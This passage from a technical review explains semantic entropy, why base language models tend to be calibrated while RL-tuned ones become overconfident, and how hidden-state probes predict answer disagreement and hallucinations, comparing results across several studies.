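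A semantic entropy probe on the prompt's final token tests for the same early knowledge. The model has read the question by then but written nothing, so a probe that predicts the entropy of future answers must be using information already in the hidden state. The probe predicts less than the adapter does, because entropy is a single number and doesn't identify the meanings. It is also more limited, since it uses one vector and is usually linear, so its failure wouldn't show that the information is absent. If the theory is right, disagreement should match the error rate in the same settings where a probe can predict a base model's disagreement. This is an inference, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters and not linear probes.

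### Testing the predictions

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models later trained with reinforcement learning or on human preferences, or for chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning first. Chain of thought undermines the argument for calibration because, on a hard maths problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.

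Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples in the desired style: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for maths only) a chain of thought. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, then extracted and grouped the answers' meanings by string matching or with another language model. They measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

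Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Such a model is wrong more often than a large one, but its answers also scatter more. The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how much depends on training and answer style:

| Calibration error | 4B | 8B | 14B |
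|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. Overconfidence may not fully explain such an extreme figure. These models normally reason at length, and forcing them to answer in a single phrase could produce unusable answers that the software groups together. The sentence results are less extreme but still far worse than the base models'.

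With chain of thought, the base models were underconfident instead. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often led by a modest margin, so confidence was well below accuracy, and agreement understated how reliable that answer was. The instruction-tuned models were also underconfident with chain of thought on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

Results from another benchmark suggest the opposite about chain of thought. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Agreement among ten samples stayed well aligned with correctness across model families, but confidence stated in words or read from token probabilities did not.

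The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't rule out calibration in these settings, even though it doesn't guarantee it. The teams also measured different things. Müller and colleagues summarise their results mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if accuracy were 20 points above confidence at every level. On multiple-choice questions, they had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, so an answer could have only two meanings. Their benchmark is good evidence that agreement remains informative when models reason, but weaker evidence that the confidence percentages match accuracy.

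### Why reinforcement learning removes the guarantee

The whole argument depends on the loss. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, one candidate answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model can't tell which case it is facing. It gives the first answer with probability $q$. The pretraining loss is

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=0.6$, so confidence equals accuracy. Reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward. With one point for a correct answer, that is

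$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model now gives the first answer every time, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. Its answers have improved, since the share of correct samples has risen from 52% to 60%, but agreement no longer carries any information about doubt.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the common reinforcement learning algorithms, in which repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. It extends the explanation to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That method rewards widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities and doesn't tie either probability to a frequency. The reward can also add bias. Earlier research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the models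 used for scoring often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

The cleanest comparison in the Apple experiments follows Mistral-7B through its later training. Supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same kind of loss as pretraining to example answers, left the model reasonably well calibrated. Adding direct preference optimisation made its calibration significantly worse. This suggests that the training objective matters more than instruction tuning as such, although the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

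Xie and colleagues found that the damage is partly reversible. They used supervised learning to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, on seven tasks. Its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas more reinforcement learning or preference optimisation on the same data made its confidence less reliable. They measured confidence from token probabilities rather than repeated answers, so the result may not carry over fully to agreement. Their method also needed labels, because for the open-ended tasks they trained only on the model's own correct solutions.

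### Averages and single answers

Even perfect calibration only describes accuracy across a set of questions. If a calibrated model has 90% confidence in its top answers to 1,000 questions, about 100 of those answers are wrong, and they have the same confidence as the right ones. The average can also hide differences between subjects. A model that is always right about geography and right 80% of the time about medicine could have 90% confidence in both and still look calibrated on an even mix of questions.

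If a model were perfectly calibrated, any answer it gave with 100% confidence would be right, but real models are only approximately calibrated. If a tenth of the questions get the same answer in every sample and 15% of those answers are wrong, this adds only about 0.015 to the average calibration error. A model with an overall error of 0.02 can therefore still give the same wrong answer every time on some questions. Errors in the pretraining text can also cause repeated mistakes, because where most of the text repeats a misconception, a model lowers its loss by repeating it too.

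Calibration doesn't guarantee a good detector either. A model that is 60% confident on every question and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it never varies. Confidence has to be spread out to be useful. On maths problems, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rare answers were mostly wrong and very frequent ones mostly right, while answers of medium frequency could be either.

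The guarantee also covers only the most common answer. Suppose a user receives one random sample on questions with 70% confidence. The sample has the top meaning 70% of the time, and the top meaning is right 70% of the time, so the sample has the top meaning and is right in 49% of cases. When the top meaning is wrong, the sample can still be right if it has a different meaning. This adds at most $0.3\times0.3$, or 9%, which happens if the model puts all its remaining probability on the correct answer. A single sample is therefore right between 49% and 58% of the time.

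The theory applies less directly to semantic entropy, which depends on the whole distribution over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the whole distribution is too strong a property to expect in general. The 6/3/1 and 6/1/1/1/1 splits differ in entropy but share a semantic confidence of 0.6, and calibration determines only the average accuracy at that confidence. The theory supports entropy as a warning sign only because entropy usually rises as the largest share falls. It would apply more directly to a probe trained to predict the largest share.

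## Training a probe to predict disagreement from one hidden state

Measuring semantic entropy usually requires sampling five to ten extra answers per question, which makes answering take five to ten times as much compute. A semantic entropy probe requires this sampling only for training. Researchers sample repeatedly on a few thousand questions to train the probe, which then predicts semantic entropy from one hidden state per question. Kossen and colleagues presented the method at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and later teams have modified it.

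### The recipe

The procedure has five steps. The first three apply to each training question $x$, and the last two to the whole set:

1. The model answers once by greedy decoding, and the software stores the hidden state $h$ at one chosen layer and token position.
2. The model answers ten more times at temperature 1.
3. An entailment model groups the ten answers into semantic clusters, whose shares give the entropy $H(x)$.
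4. A threshold $\gamma^*$ divides the questions into high entropy (label 1) and low entropy (label 0).
5. Logistic regression learns to predict the label from $h$.

For a new question, the model runs once and the probe returns the probability that entropy is high. No step uses a reference answer. Kossen and colleagues use questions from standard datasets, but they point out that any unlabelled questions would work, including ones written by another language model.

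The sampling in step 2 leaves out some rare answers, which slightly lowers the measured entropy. When choosing each token, the software considers only the 50 most likely tokens and, among these, only the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability.

The threshold in step 4 makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. With $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ for the two group averages,

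$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\left[\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{j:\,H_j\geq\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.23 and 2.30. Putting three questions in the low group and three in the high group gives a total squared error of 1.14, while putting four in the low group gives 1.11, the smallest possible. The question with entropy 0.90, whose answers might split 6/3/1, therefore counts as low. The model can thus give different answers to a question labeled "low", and the same question could count as high in another dataset.

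Kossen and colleagues use two classes partly because the probe will eventually be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, and partly to allow a fair comparison with accuracy probes. The probe still outputs a probability, so it can rank questions within each class. They also tried splitting the questions evenly between the classes, which did slightly worse. Soft labels, which give questions near the threshold a value between 0 and 1, did not improve results in early tests. For sentence-long answers from Llama-2-70B, dropping training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, where the classes are hardest to tell apart, helped a little.

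Questions cannot always be split evenly into high and low entropy. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that a substantial share of TriviaQA questions had near-zero entropy for the model Qwen3-4B. If more than half the questions have an entropy of exactly zero, the median is also zero, and one answer that differs from the rest is enough to make a question "high".

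In step 5, the probe computes $p_j=\sigma(\theta^\top h_j+b)$ for each question, and training minimises

$$-\sum_j\left[y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $y_j$ is the label. The first part penalises confident wrong predictions, and the second keeps the weights small. The second part matters because the probe has far more weights than training examples. Kossen and colleagues used about 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. A hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, and for their summary results they joined the states of five neighbouring layers, which makes 20,480 weights. With so many weights, a linear probe can usually fit 2,000 labels perfectly even if they are random, so only its performance on new questions is informative.

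### Where the probe reads

The probe can take as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the greedy answer. Papers often call these positions TBG (token before generating) and SLT (second-last token, because an end-of-text token follows it). The training target is the same for both, since entropy is defined for the question rather than for a particular answer.

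Reading the hidden state before the answer takes less compute, and it lets a system decline a question or look something up before it writes anything. In Kossen and colleagues' prompts, this position always falls at the end of "Answer:", so the token is the same for every question and any difference between hidden states comes from how the model processed the earlier text. At the end of the answer, the hidden state also reflects what the model wrote, which gave slightly better predictions for short answers.

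Rakasi and colleagues compared the positions on programming problems and found no consistent winner. Their probe was a small neural network that read the last three layers together. The AUROC for predicting high entropy was:

| Model | Before the program | At the program's end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.62 | 0.88 |

These differences may be mostly chance. All the accuracies in the same set of results are multiples of 0.04, which suggests a test set of only about 25 problems.

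The best layer also depends on the length of the answer. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues got their best results from late layers, such as layers 28 to 32 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B. For sentence-long answers, performance more often peaked in the middle layers. They suggest that the last layers mainly serve to predict the next token, which in a long sentence often depends more on grammar than on the content of the answer.

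Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, trained entropy probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at every layer of seven newer models. They chose the best layer by how well its probe predicted entropy on held-out questions, so this step needs no answer key either. The best layer was between half and about two thirds of the way up in six of the models, and was layer 34 of 36 in the seventh, Ministral 8B.

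Not every detector called a "semantic entropy probe" is trained on this target. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes one with that name that joins the hidden states from both positions, but trains it on labels that mark each answer as correct or hallucinated. This detector is therefore an accuracy probe, and its results are no evidence about label-free training.

### How well the probe predicts entropy

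Kossen and colleagues tested probes on short answers from four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. In the later layers, the probes distinguished high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They also worked for sentence-long answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B. These results don't show whether the probes predict wrong answers equally well.

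On the same models and datasets, entropy probes predicted entropy with a clearly higher AUROC than accuracy probes predicted correctness. This fits Kossen and colleagues' view that disagreement is more internal to the model than correctness is, but it would also happen if entropy depended strongly on some obvious feature of the question.

To rule out such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find. Adding these passages to the prompts raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50, equivalent to going from about six equally likely meanings to fewer than two. Without the passages, the probe's predicted probability of high entropy was mostly around 0.9. It fell when they were added, even though the probe had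 been trained only on prompts without them.

A probe that only recognised difficult topics would have given the same score in both conditions, so this is good evidence against the simplest shortcut. The probe could still be using another one, because the hidden state at the end of the answer might reveal that the model had copied a phrase from a passage, or just that the prompt was long. An irrelevant passage of the same length would be a useful control, because the model's entropy should then stay high, and so should the score of a probe that tracks it. It would also help to know whether the probe can pick out the questions on which the model remains unsure despite the passage, which a drop in the average score doesn't show.

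The starting accuracy of 26% is also surprisingly low. In the main experiments, where the prompt contained five worked examples, the same model answered 64.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly. A difference in prompts may explain the gap. If so, some of the initial disagreement came from confusion about what kind of answer to give, which a passage might reduce for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

### The model's doubt or the type of question?

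The clearest example of a shortcut comes from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The probe for Llama-2-7B reached a very high AUROC on it even in early layers, where the model has done little of the computation needed to answer. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting yes-no questions, which are common in BioASQ but not in their other three datasets.

If every sampled answer amounts to yes or no, there are at most two clusters, so the entropy can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Ten answers to an open question can have an entropy as high as 2.30. If the threshold is above 0.69, every yes-no question is labeled low entropy because of its form, even when five answers are yes and five are no.

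This shortcut can produce a high AUROC. Suppose 30% of the questions are yes-no questions, and 90% of these have low entropy, compared with 20% of the open questions. A detector that only recognised yes-no questions would have an AUROC of 0.80, well within the range that Kossen and colleagues report. Computing the AUROC separately for yes-no and open questions would reveal the problem, because this detector would score 0.5 on both.

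A probe might also pick up how hard a question is for language models in general. If so, another model's hidden states should work just as well as the model's own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this for correctness in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states at the end of the question or those of a different model reading the same question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the questions covered factual knowledge and mathematics.

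On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that detects from Gemma's hidden states that Gemma will succeed usually predicts Llama's success too. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these questions, each model's own states predicted its correctness better on all three factual datasets, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

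The factual advantage was small. After the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside model, the advantage averaged over layers ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for the three smaller models. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from each model's attempt to recall a fact.

The choice of questions may exaggerate even this advantage. The outside probe was trained on all the training questions, where signs that the other model would succeed usually meant that the target model would too. On the selected questions, the same signs mislead the probe, which could explain part of the gap. But those signs would still have to be specific to one model, so the result remains evidence that hidden states contain information about more than a question's general difficulty.

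The results are only indirect evidence about entropy probes, because Ashuach and colleagues predicted correctness. A direct test would train one probe to predict Llama's entropy from Llama's hidden states and another to predict it from Gemma's. If disagreement is more internal to a model than correctness, Llama's own states should have a larger advantage here than in predicting correctness. A probe that picks up only general difficulty could still be a useful warning system, but it wouldn't detect when a particular model had learned the answer.

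### Semantic Self-Distillation

An entropy probe predicts a single number, so it can't identify the different answers. Semantic Self-Distillation, the method of Phillips and colleagues, predicts a distribution over answers. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the teacher is the set of answers sampled from the language model, and the student is a neural network whose only input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

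For each of 4,000 training questions, the language model gives 32 answers at temperature 1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the researchers reduce the vectors to the 16 directions in which the answers vary most. They don't need an entailment model, because they never sort the answers into clusters. From the hidden state $h$, the student predicts a probability density over answer vectors $z$:

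$$q_\phi(z\mid h)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\!\left(z;\,\mu_k(h),\,\Sigma_k(h)\right)$$

This is a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, each a bell-shaped distribution. Gaussian $k$ is centred at $\mu_k$ and contains a share $\pi_k$ of the total probability. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ gives its spread in each of the 16 directions and is diagonal, so the student doesn't have to learn how the directions vary together. Each Gaussian resembles a semantic cluster without sharp edges. The best number of Gaussians ranged from one to ten, depending on the language model.

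Training adjusts the student's weights $\phi$ to make the sampled answers as probable as possible. With $S=32$ samples per question, it maximises

$$\sum_x\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log q_\phi\!\left(z^{(s)}\mid h(x)\right)$$

If the clouds are too narrow, some answers fall where the density is almost zero, which the logarithm penalizes heavily, and if they are too wide, the density is low everywhere. The best possible student reproduces the distribution of the model's answers, right or wrong, so this objective doesn't need correctness labels either.

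To turn the density into a single uncertainty score, Phillips and colleagues use the Rényi entropy of order 2:

$$H_2=-\log\int q_\phi(z\mid h)^2\,dz=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_i\pi_j\,\mathcal N\!\left(\mu_i;\,\mu_j,\,\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j\right)$$

For clusters, the corresponding quantity is the negative logarithm of the chance that two sampled answers agree. The 6/3/1 split has an agreement chance of 0.46, so its score would be $-\ln 0.46$, or 0.78. The researchers chose this entropy because it has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures, whereas ordinary entropy generally has to be estimated by drawing samples from the density.

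The formula takes account of how far apart the answers are, so nearly identical answers add less uncertainty than unrelated ones. Two equally likely, widely separated clouds of the same width score $\ln 2$ (0.69) higher than a single cloud. If their centres are only two standard deviations apart, the difference shrinks to 0.38 because the clouds overlap. As with other embedding scores, this can hide contradictions between similar answers. Unlike semantic entropy, the score has no natural zero and can be negative when the clouds are very narrow, so it is useful mainly for comparing questions.

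Unlike an entropy probe's output, the density can also be evaluated at a particular answer. Phillips and colleagues paired each question with either the model's own answer or an answer to some other question. The density separated the two with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99, but it was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, they picked whichever of four options had the highest density. This was correct 29% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing. The student evidently learns what kind of answer to expect, but only roughly which answer.

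The student reproduces the spread of the answers more faithfully for some language models than for others. Phillips and colleagues ranked 1,000 TriviaQA questions by the student's entropy and again by the spread of each question's 32 sampled answers. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over 16 versions of the student, the correlation was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. They recommend measuring this correlation on held-out questions before relying on a student.

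Wider or deeper students were hardly better at detecting wrong answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the hidden state itself is the bottleneck. Giving the student the three deepest layers together raised the correlation slightly for Ministral and Llama but lowered it to 0.20 for Qwen. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the input was larger but the training set was not. Another possible reason is that the best layer for an entropy probe on this Qwen model was layer 20 of 36, which the three deepest layers leave out.

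### Probes on search agents

Sampling takes even more compute for an agent that uses tools, because each sample is a complete run with its own searches. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trained entropy probes on a small agent built from Qwen-1.5B. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, which typically require combining several facts, by writing a web query and reading the results. For each question, they collected 20 complete runs, clustered the final answers by meaning and labelled the entropy high or low. The probes used the hidden state after the agent had seen the search results, and probes on later layers did better.

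Shi and colleagues are concerned with what happens when an agent passes its work to another program. Suppose an agent gives three possible queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 on one question, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 on another. The entropies are 0.23 and 1.10, but in both cases the search tool receives only the top query. No score computed from that query alone can recover the difference. They call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain decision reaches the next program in the same form as a confident one.

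They compared four kinds of information that the next program might receive, and measured how well each predicted whether the agent's answers had high entropy:

| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

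The accuracies look less impressive beside a trivial baseline. By the strict cutoff that Shi and colleagues use elsewhere, about 79% of the questions had high entropy. If the same cutoff applies here, always predicting "high" would do as well as using the description in words, and only the hidden state would clearly beat it. Comparing the hidden state with a single score is also somewhat uneven, since the hidden state contains many more numbers.

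HotpotQA's difficulty labels don't explain the agent's disagreement. Among 200 questions at each level, 78% of the easy ones, 82% of the medium and 77% of the hard had high entropy, so a probe could gain almost nothing from detecting the official difficulty. It could still use other features of a run. If it detected poor search results, it would be picking up a real cause of the disagreement. Relying on whether a question is yes-no would instead be a shortcut, the same problem as with the probe on BioASQ.

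## How well the probes predict hallucination

A probe can predict disagreement well but detect hallucinations poorly, because a model may repeat a wrong answer in every sample or give several different answers that are all correct. Researchers therefore have to grade the model's answers to test detection, even though they trained the probe without grades. The two main alternatives to the probe are accuracy probes and sampled semantic entropy, which researchers compute from new samples for each question.

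### The 2024 result

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, Kossen and colleagues found little difference between the entropy probe and the accuracy probe, even though the entropy probe was trained without correctness labels. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probe's AUROC was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher than the accuracy probe's.

On new datasets, the entropy probe did better in all six combinations. Its lead ranged from 2.2 points for sentence-long answers from Llama-2-70B to 10.5 points for short answers from Mistral 7B. It performed almost as well as sampled semantic entropy.

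Kossen and colleagues describe this transfer test in two conflicting ways. According to the captions of their layer-by-layer plots, they trained each probe on every dataset except the one used for testing. According to the main text and appendix, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. The appendix explicitly applies this second description to the tables and bar charts, so the leads of 2.2 to 10.5 points come from probes trained on a single dataset. This is a hard test for an accuracy probe, because it can't learn from one dataset which cues hold in others. Training on three datasets might have narrowed the gap.

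The two probes differed in their layers as well as their training target, because each type used the five neighbouring layers that worked best for it on familiar data. For Mistral 7B, the entropy probe used layers 28 to 32 and the accuracy probe used layers 12 to 16, so some of the entropy probe's 10.5-point lead could come from the choice of layers. The lead was particularly large on BioASQ, where the many yes-no questions may have helped the entropy probe.

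### A test on seven newer models

Phillips and colleagues compared the same detectors in 2026 as part of their work on Semantic Self-Distillation. They used seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 questions from each dataset and tested on 1,000 others. All the probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and another language model, Qwen3-8B, graded the answers. The average AUROCs were:

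| Detector | Extra answers per question | Training needs graded answers | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic entropy | 32 | No | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Accuracy probe | 0 | Yes | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Entropy probe | 0 | No | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Self-distillation student | 0 | No | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The accuracy probe beat the entropy probe for six of the seven models on TriviaQA and for all seven on MMLU. The average gap on TriviaQA is only 1.2 points, and for most individual models it could be due to chance. The 5.1-point gap on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance. These results are all for questions that resemble the training set, so they don't contradict the 2024 finding about new datasets, but they do suggest that correctness labels are worth having for such questions.

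An entropy probe can perform poorly because it predicts entropy badly or because entropy is a poor guide to errors. On MMLU, sampled entropy scored lower than the accuracy probe, so even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would have scored lower too. MMLU requires more reasoning than TriviaQA, and Phillips and colleagues expected disagreement to be less informative there. On TriviaQA, sampled entropy was the best detector, and the probe scored 4.5 points lower because it predicted entropy imperfectly. Better probes could recover some of that loss, but improving the results on MMLU would probably require training on a different target.

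However, a probe can predict hallucination better than sampled entropy does. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the entropy probe had an AUROC of 0.643, compared with 0.605 for sampled entropy. A likely reason is that sampled entropy is exactly zero for every question on which all the sampled answers agree. It can't rank those questions against each other, so each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer counts as half a success in the AUROC. A probe gives each question its own score, so it can pick up differences that a finite sample misses.

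Phillips and colleagues also report that their self-distillation student detected hallucinations slightly better than the spread of the sampled answers it had learned to imitate (0.708 against 0.699 on TriviaQA). This comparison favors the student because it uses answer vectors reduced to 16 dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the spread of the sampled answers reached 0.757, while the student stayed at about 0.70. The simpler entropy probe also detects hallucinations better than the student.

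### From an AUROC to missed errors and false alarms

For a given AUROC, the number of missed errors depends on the threshold and on the score distributions of right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

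where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $d=1$, the AUROC is 0.76, almost exactly the entropy probe's average on TriviaQA. The seven models answered about 40% of those questions wrongly, so 1,000 answers would include 400 wrong and 600 right ones. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Flag answers that score above | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
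|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 360 | 40 | 367 |
| 0.5 | 277 | 123 | 185 |
| 1.28 | 156 | 244 | 60 |

At the middle threshold, 60% of the flagged answers and 23% of the unflagged answers are wrong. Catching 90% of the errors requires flagging 727 of the 1,000 answers, which may be acceptable if each flag triggers a quick search, but not if an expert has to check each flagged answer.

By the same calculation, if 60 false alarms are acceptable, the entropy probe catches 156 errors, an accuracy probe with an AUROC of 0.771 catches 163, and sampled entropy, with an AUROC of 0.804, catches 189. The choice between the two probes therefore matters little here, but sampling catches about a fifth more errors than the entropy probe.

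The share of wrong answers matters even more. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the middle threshold would catch 69 of them and raise 278 false alarms. Only one flag in five would be correct, although the AUROC would still be 0.76. A detector that works acceptably on a weak model can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a strong one, which makes fewer errors, even if it ranks answers equally well.

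### A better target without labels

If entropy limits the probe, another label-free target might do better. Cao and colleagues trained probes on their Clustered Self-Assessment score, the probability that a model picks its own answer from a multiple-choice list of its sampled answers. They trained on 70% of their TriviaQA questions and tested on the remaining 30% and on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They also trained an entropy probe and an accuracy probe on the same questions for comparison. They used 16 samples per question to compute both the self-assessment and entropy targets.

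With Qwen2.5-32B, the probe trained on the raw self-assessment score performed about as well as the accuracy probe on TriviaQA and substantially better than the other two probes on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that its training target is more accurate. With 16 samples, the self-assessment score itself reached an AUROC of 0.941 on TriviaQA and 0.851 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.871 and 0.812 for semantic entropy.

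The main comparison uses the Brier score, which puts the entropy probe at a disadvantage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and lower is better. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and a detector gives every wrong answer a 0.4 probability of error and every right one 0.2. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its Brier score is 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time. An entropy probe outputs the probability of high entropy, which need not equal the probability of an error, whereas the self-assessment score is meant to be the probability that the answer is right. The transfer test also covers only one pair of datasets, both of short factual questions.

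The same experiments suggest using the probability the model assigned to its answer as a baseline that any probe ought to beat. This baseline requires neither training nor extra samples. On TriviaQA, it detected errors better than semantic entropy from 16 samples for all seven models that Cao and colleagues tested (AUROC 0.883 against 0.871 for Qwen2.5-32B). On Natural Questions, semantic entropy was clearly better for the five Qwen models (0.812 against 0.763 for Qwen2.5-32B) but not for the two Gemma models. Cao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage.

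How probes compare with sampling also depends on the number of samples. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.757 with two samples to 0.826 with four, 0.844 with eight and 0.871 with 16. A probe that is clearly worse than semantic entropy with 16 samples might match it with two or three, so a claim that sampling beats probing is hard to interpret without the number of samples.

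### Why entropy probes might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the entropy probe does better than accuracy probes on new datasets. They think uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states than correctness because it is internal to the model. They also suggest that accuracy probes learn features of their training dataset. For instance, if a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe can do well by recognising the topic, but this won't help on a dataset about medicine.

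The first explanation fits their finding that entropy is easier to predict than correctness on familiar data. But a probe that easily predicts its target on one dataset may not work on others, because it may rely on a feature that exists only in that dataset. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states often predict correctness about as well as the model's own. This also suggests that much of what probes detect is not internal to one model, although they did not test entropy.

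More direct evidence on dataset-specific features comes from a study in which every probe trained on correctness labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, gave linear probes 19 different kinds of input from inside a language model and tested them on seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-no questions and multiple choice. These are some of the average AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on datasets not used for training:

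| Input to the accuracy probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt compared with the text the model has already written. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. The richer inputs worked best while the format stayed the same, but their performance fell almost to chance when it changed. The three numbers worked almost as well as before.

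All these probes had the same kind of labels, so training on correctness can't be what prevents transfer. The inputs made the difference, which favours the second explanation. A hidden state with thousands of entries gives a probe many more ways to recognise the dataset than three numbers do. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, also generally transferred worse than linear ones. One of the three numbers measures uncertainty, but it gives the first explanation little support, because on its own it scored 0.42 across formats, worse than chance.

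The numbers are rough because each dataset provided only about 200 test questions and the researchers ran the transfer experiments once. With Gemma-3-12B, the rich inputs again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed considerably.

Entropy probes can learn shortcuts too, as the yes-no questions in BioASQ showed, but those shortcuts may transfer better to new datasets. Yes-no questions limit entropy in any dataset, while a model that does well on a topic in one dataset may do badly on it in another. This would explain both the tie on familiar data and the lead on new data without assuming that hidden states represent doubt in some special way. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would involve training both probes on the same layers and comparing how well each predicts its own target on a new dataset.

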